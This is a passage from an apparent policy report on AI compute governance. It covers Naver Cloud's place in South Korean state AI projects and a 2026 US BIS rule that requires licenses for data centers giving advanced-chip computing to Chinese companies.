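Naver Cloud also kept its place in other state computing projects. In September 2026, a group it led beat one led by SK Telecom for a government project to build a cybersecurity model, which offered up to 256 Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes how the government is buying 13,000 GPUs and distributing them among three cloud companies, including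 Naver Cloud. A government may find it hard to exclude a company that also helps run its computers.

These facts don't make the elimination a failure. Breaking an originality rule is a weak reason to bar a company from unrelated work, and the ministry was judging a competition, not punishing misconduct. But the case shows the difficulty of having few recipients. INCITE can replace a failed project with another from its queue, whereas South Korea had only five candidates for a national model, so each one it dropped was a large part of the program. The three original survivors went on to the third round in August, according to Money Today (2026).

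### When general law reaches computing

Conditions on an allocation do not bind companies that never ask for one, and many of the largest AI developers own or rent all the hardware they need. General law can still apply to these companies. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, effective November 19, 2026, that covers access to chips through data centers.

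Under the rule, a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the data center is. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several linked sites, or by changing a center's use after the chips arrive.

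This closes much of an old gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated that advice in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not legally import, as long as they were in a foreign data center. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the change as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping the chips.

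The rule applies whether or not anyone has accepted public money, as did the export laws under which John Reece Roth was imprisoned. But it treats existing services much as a funder treats a grantee when it threatens to withhold the next instalment. Data centers that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that need new American chips every year or two, but much less so for those that already have all the chips they want.

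The rule is too new to have an enforcement record, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027. It is also a poor model for a testing duty, because it governs who may use the chips and does not regulate what they build. It even loosens the law on finished models by formally removing an export classification for AI model weights. BIS adopted that classification in January 2025 as part of a wider set of controls, and said four months later that it would not enforce them.
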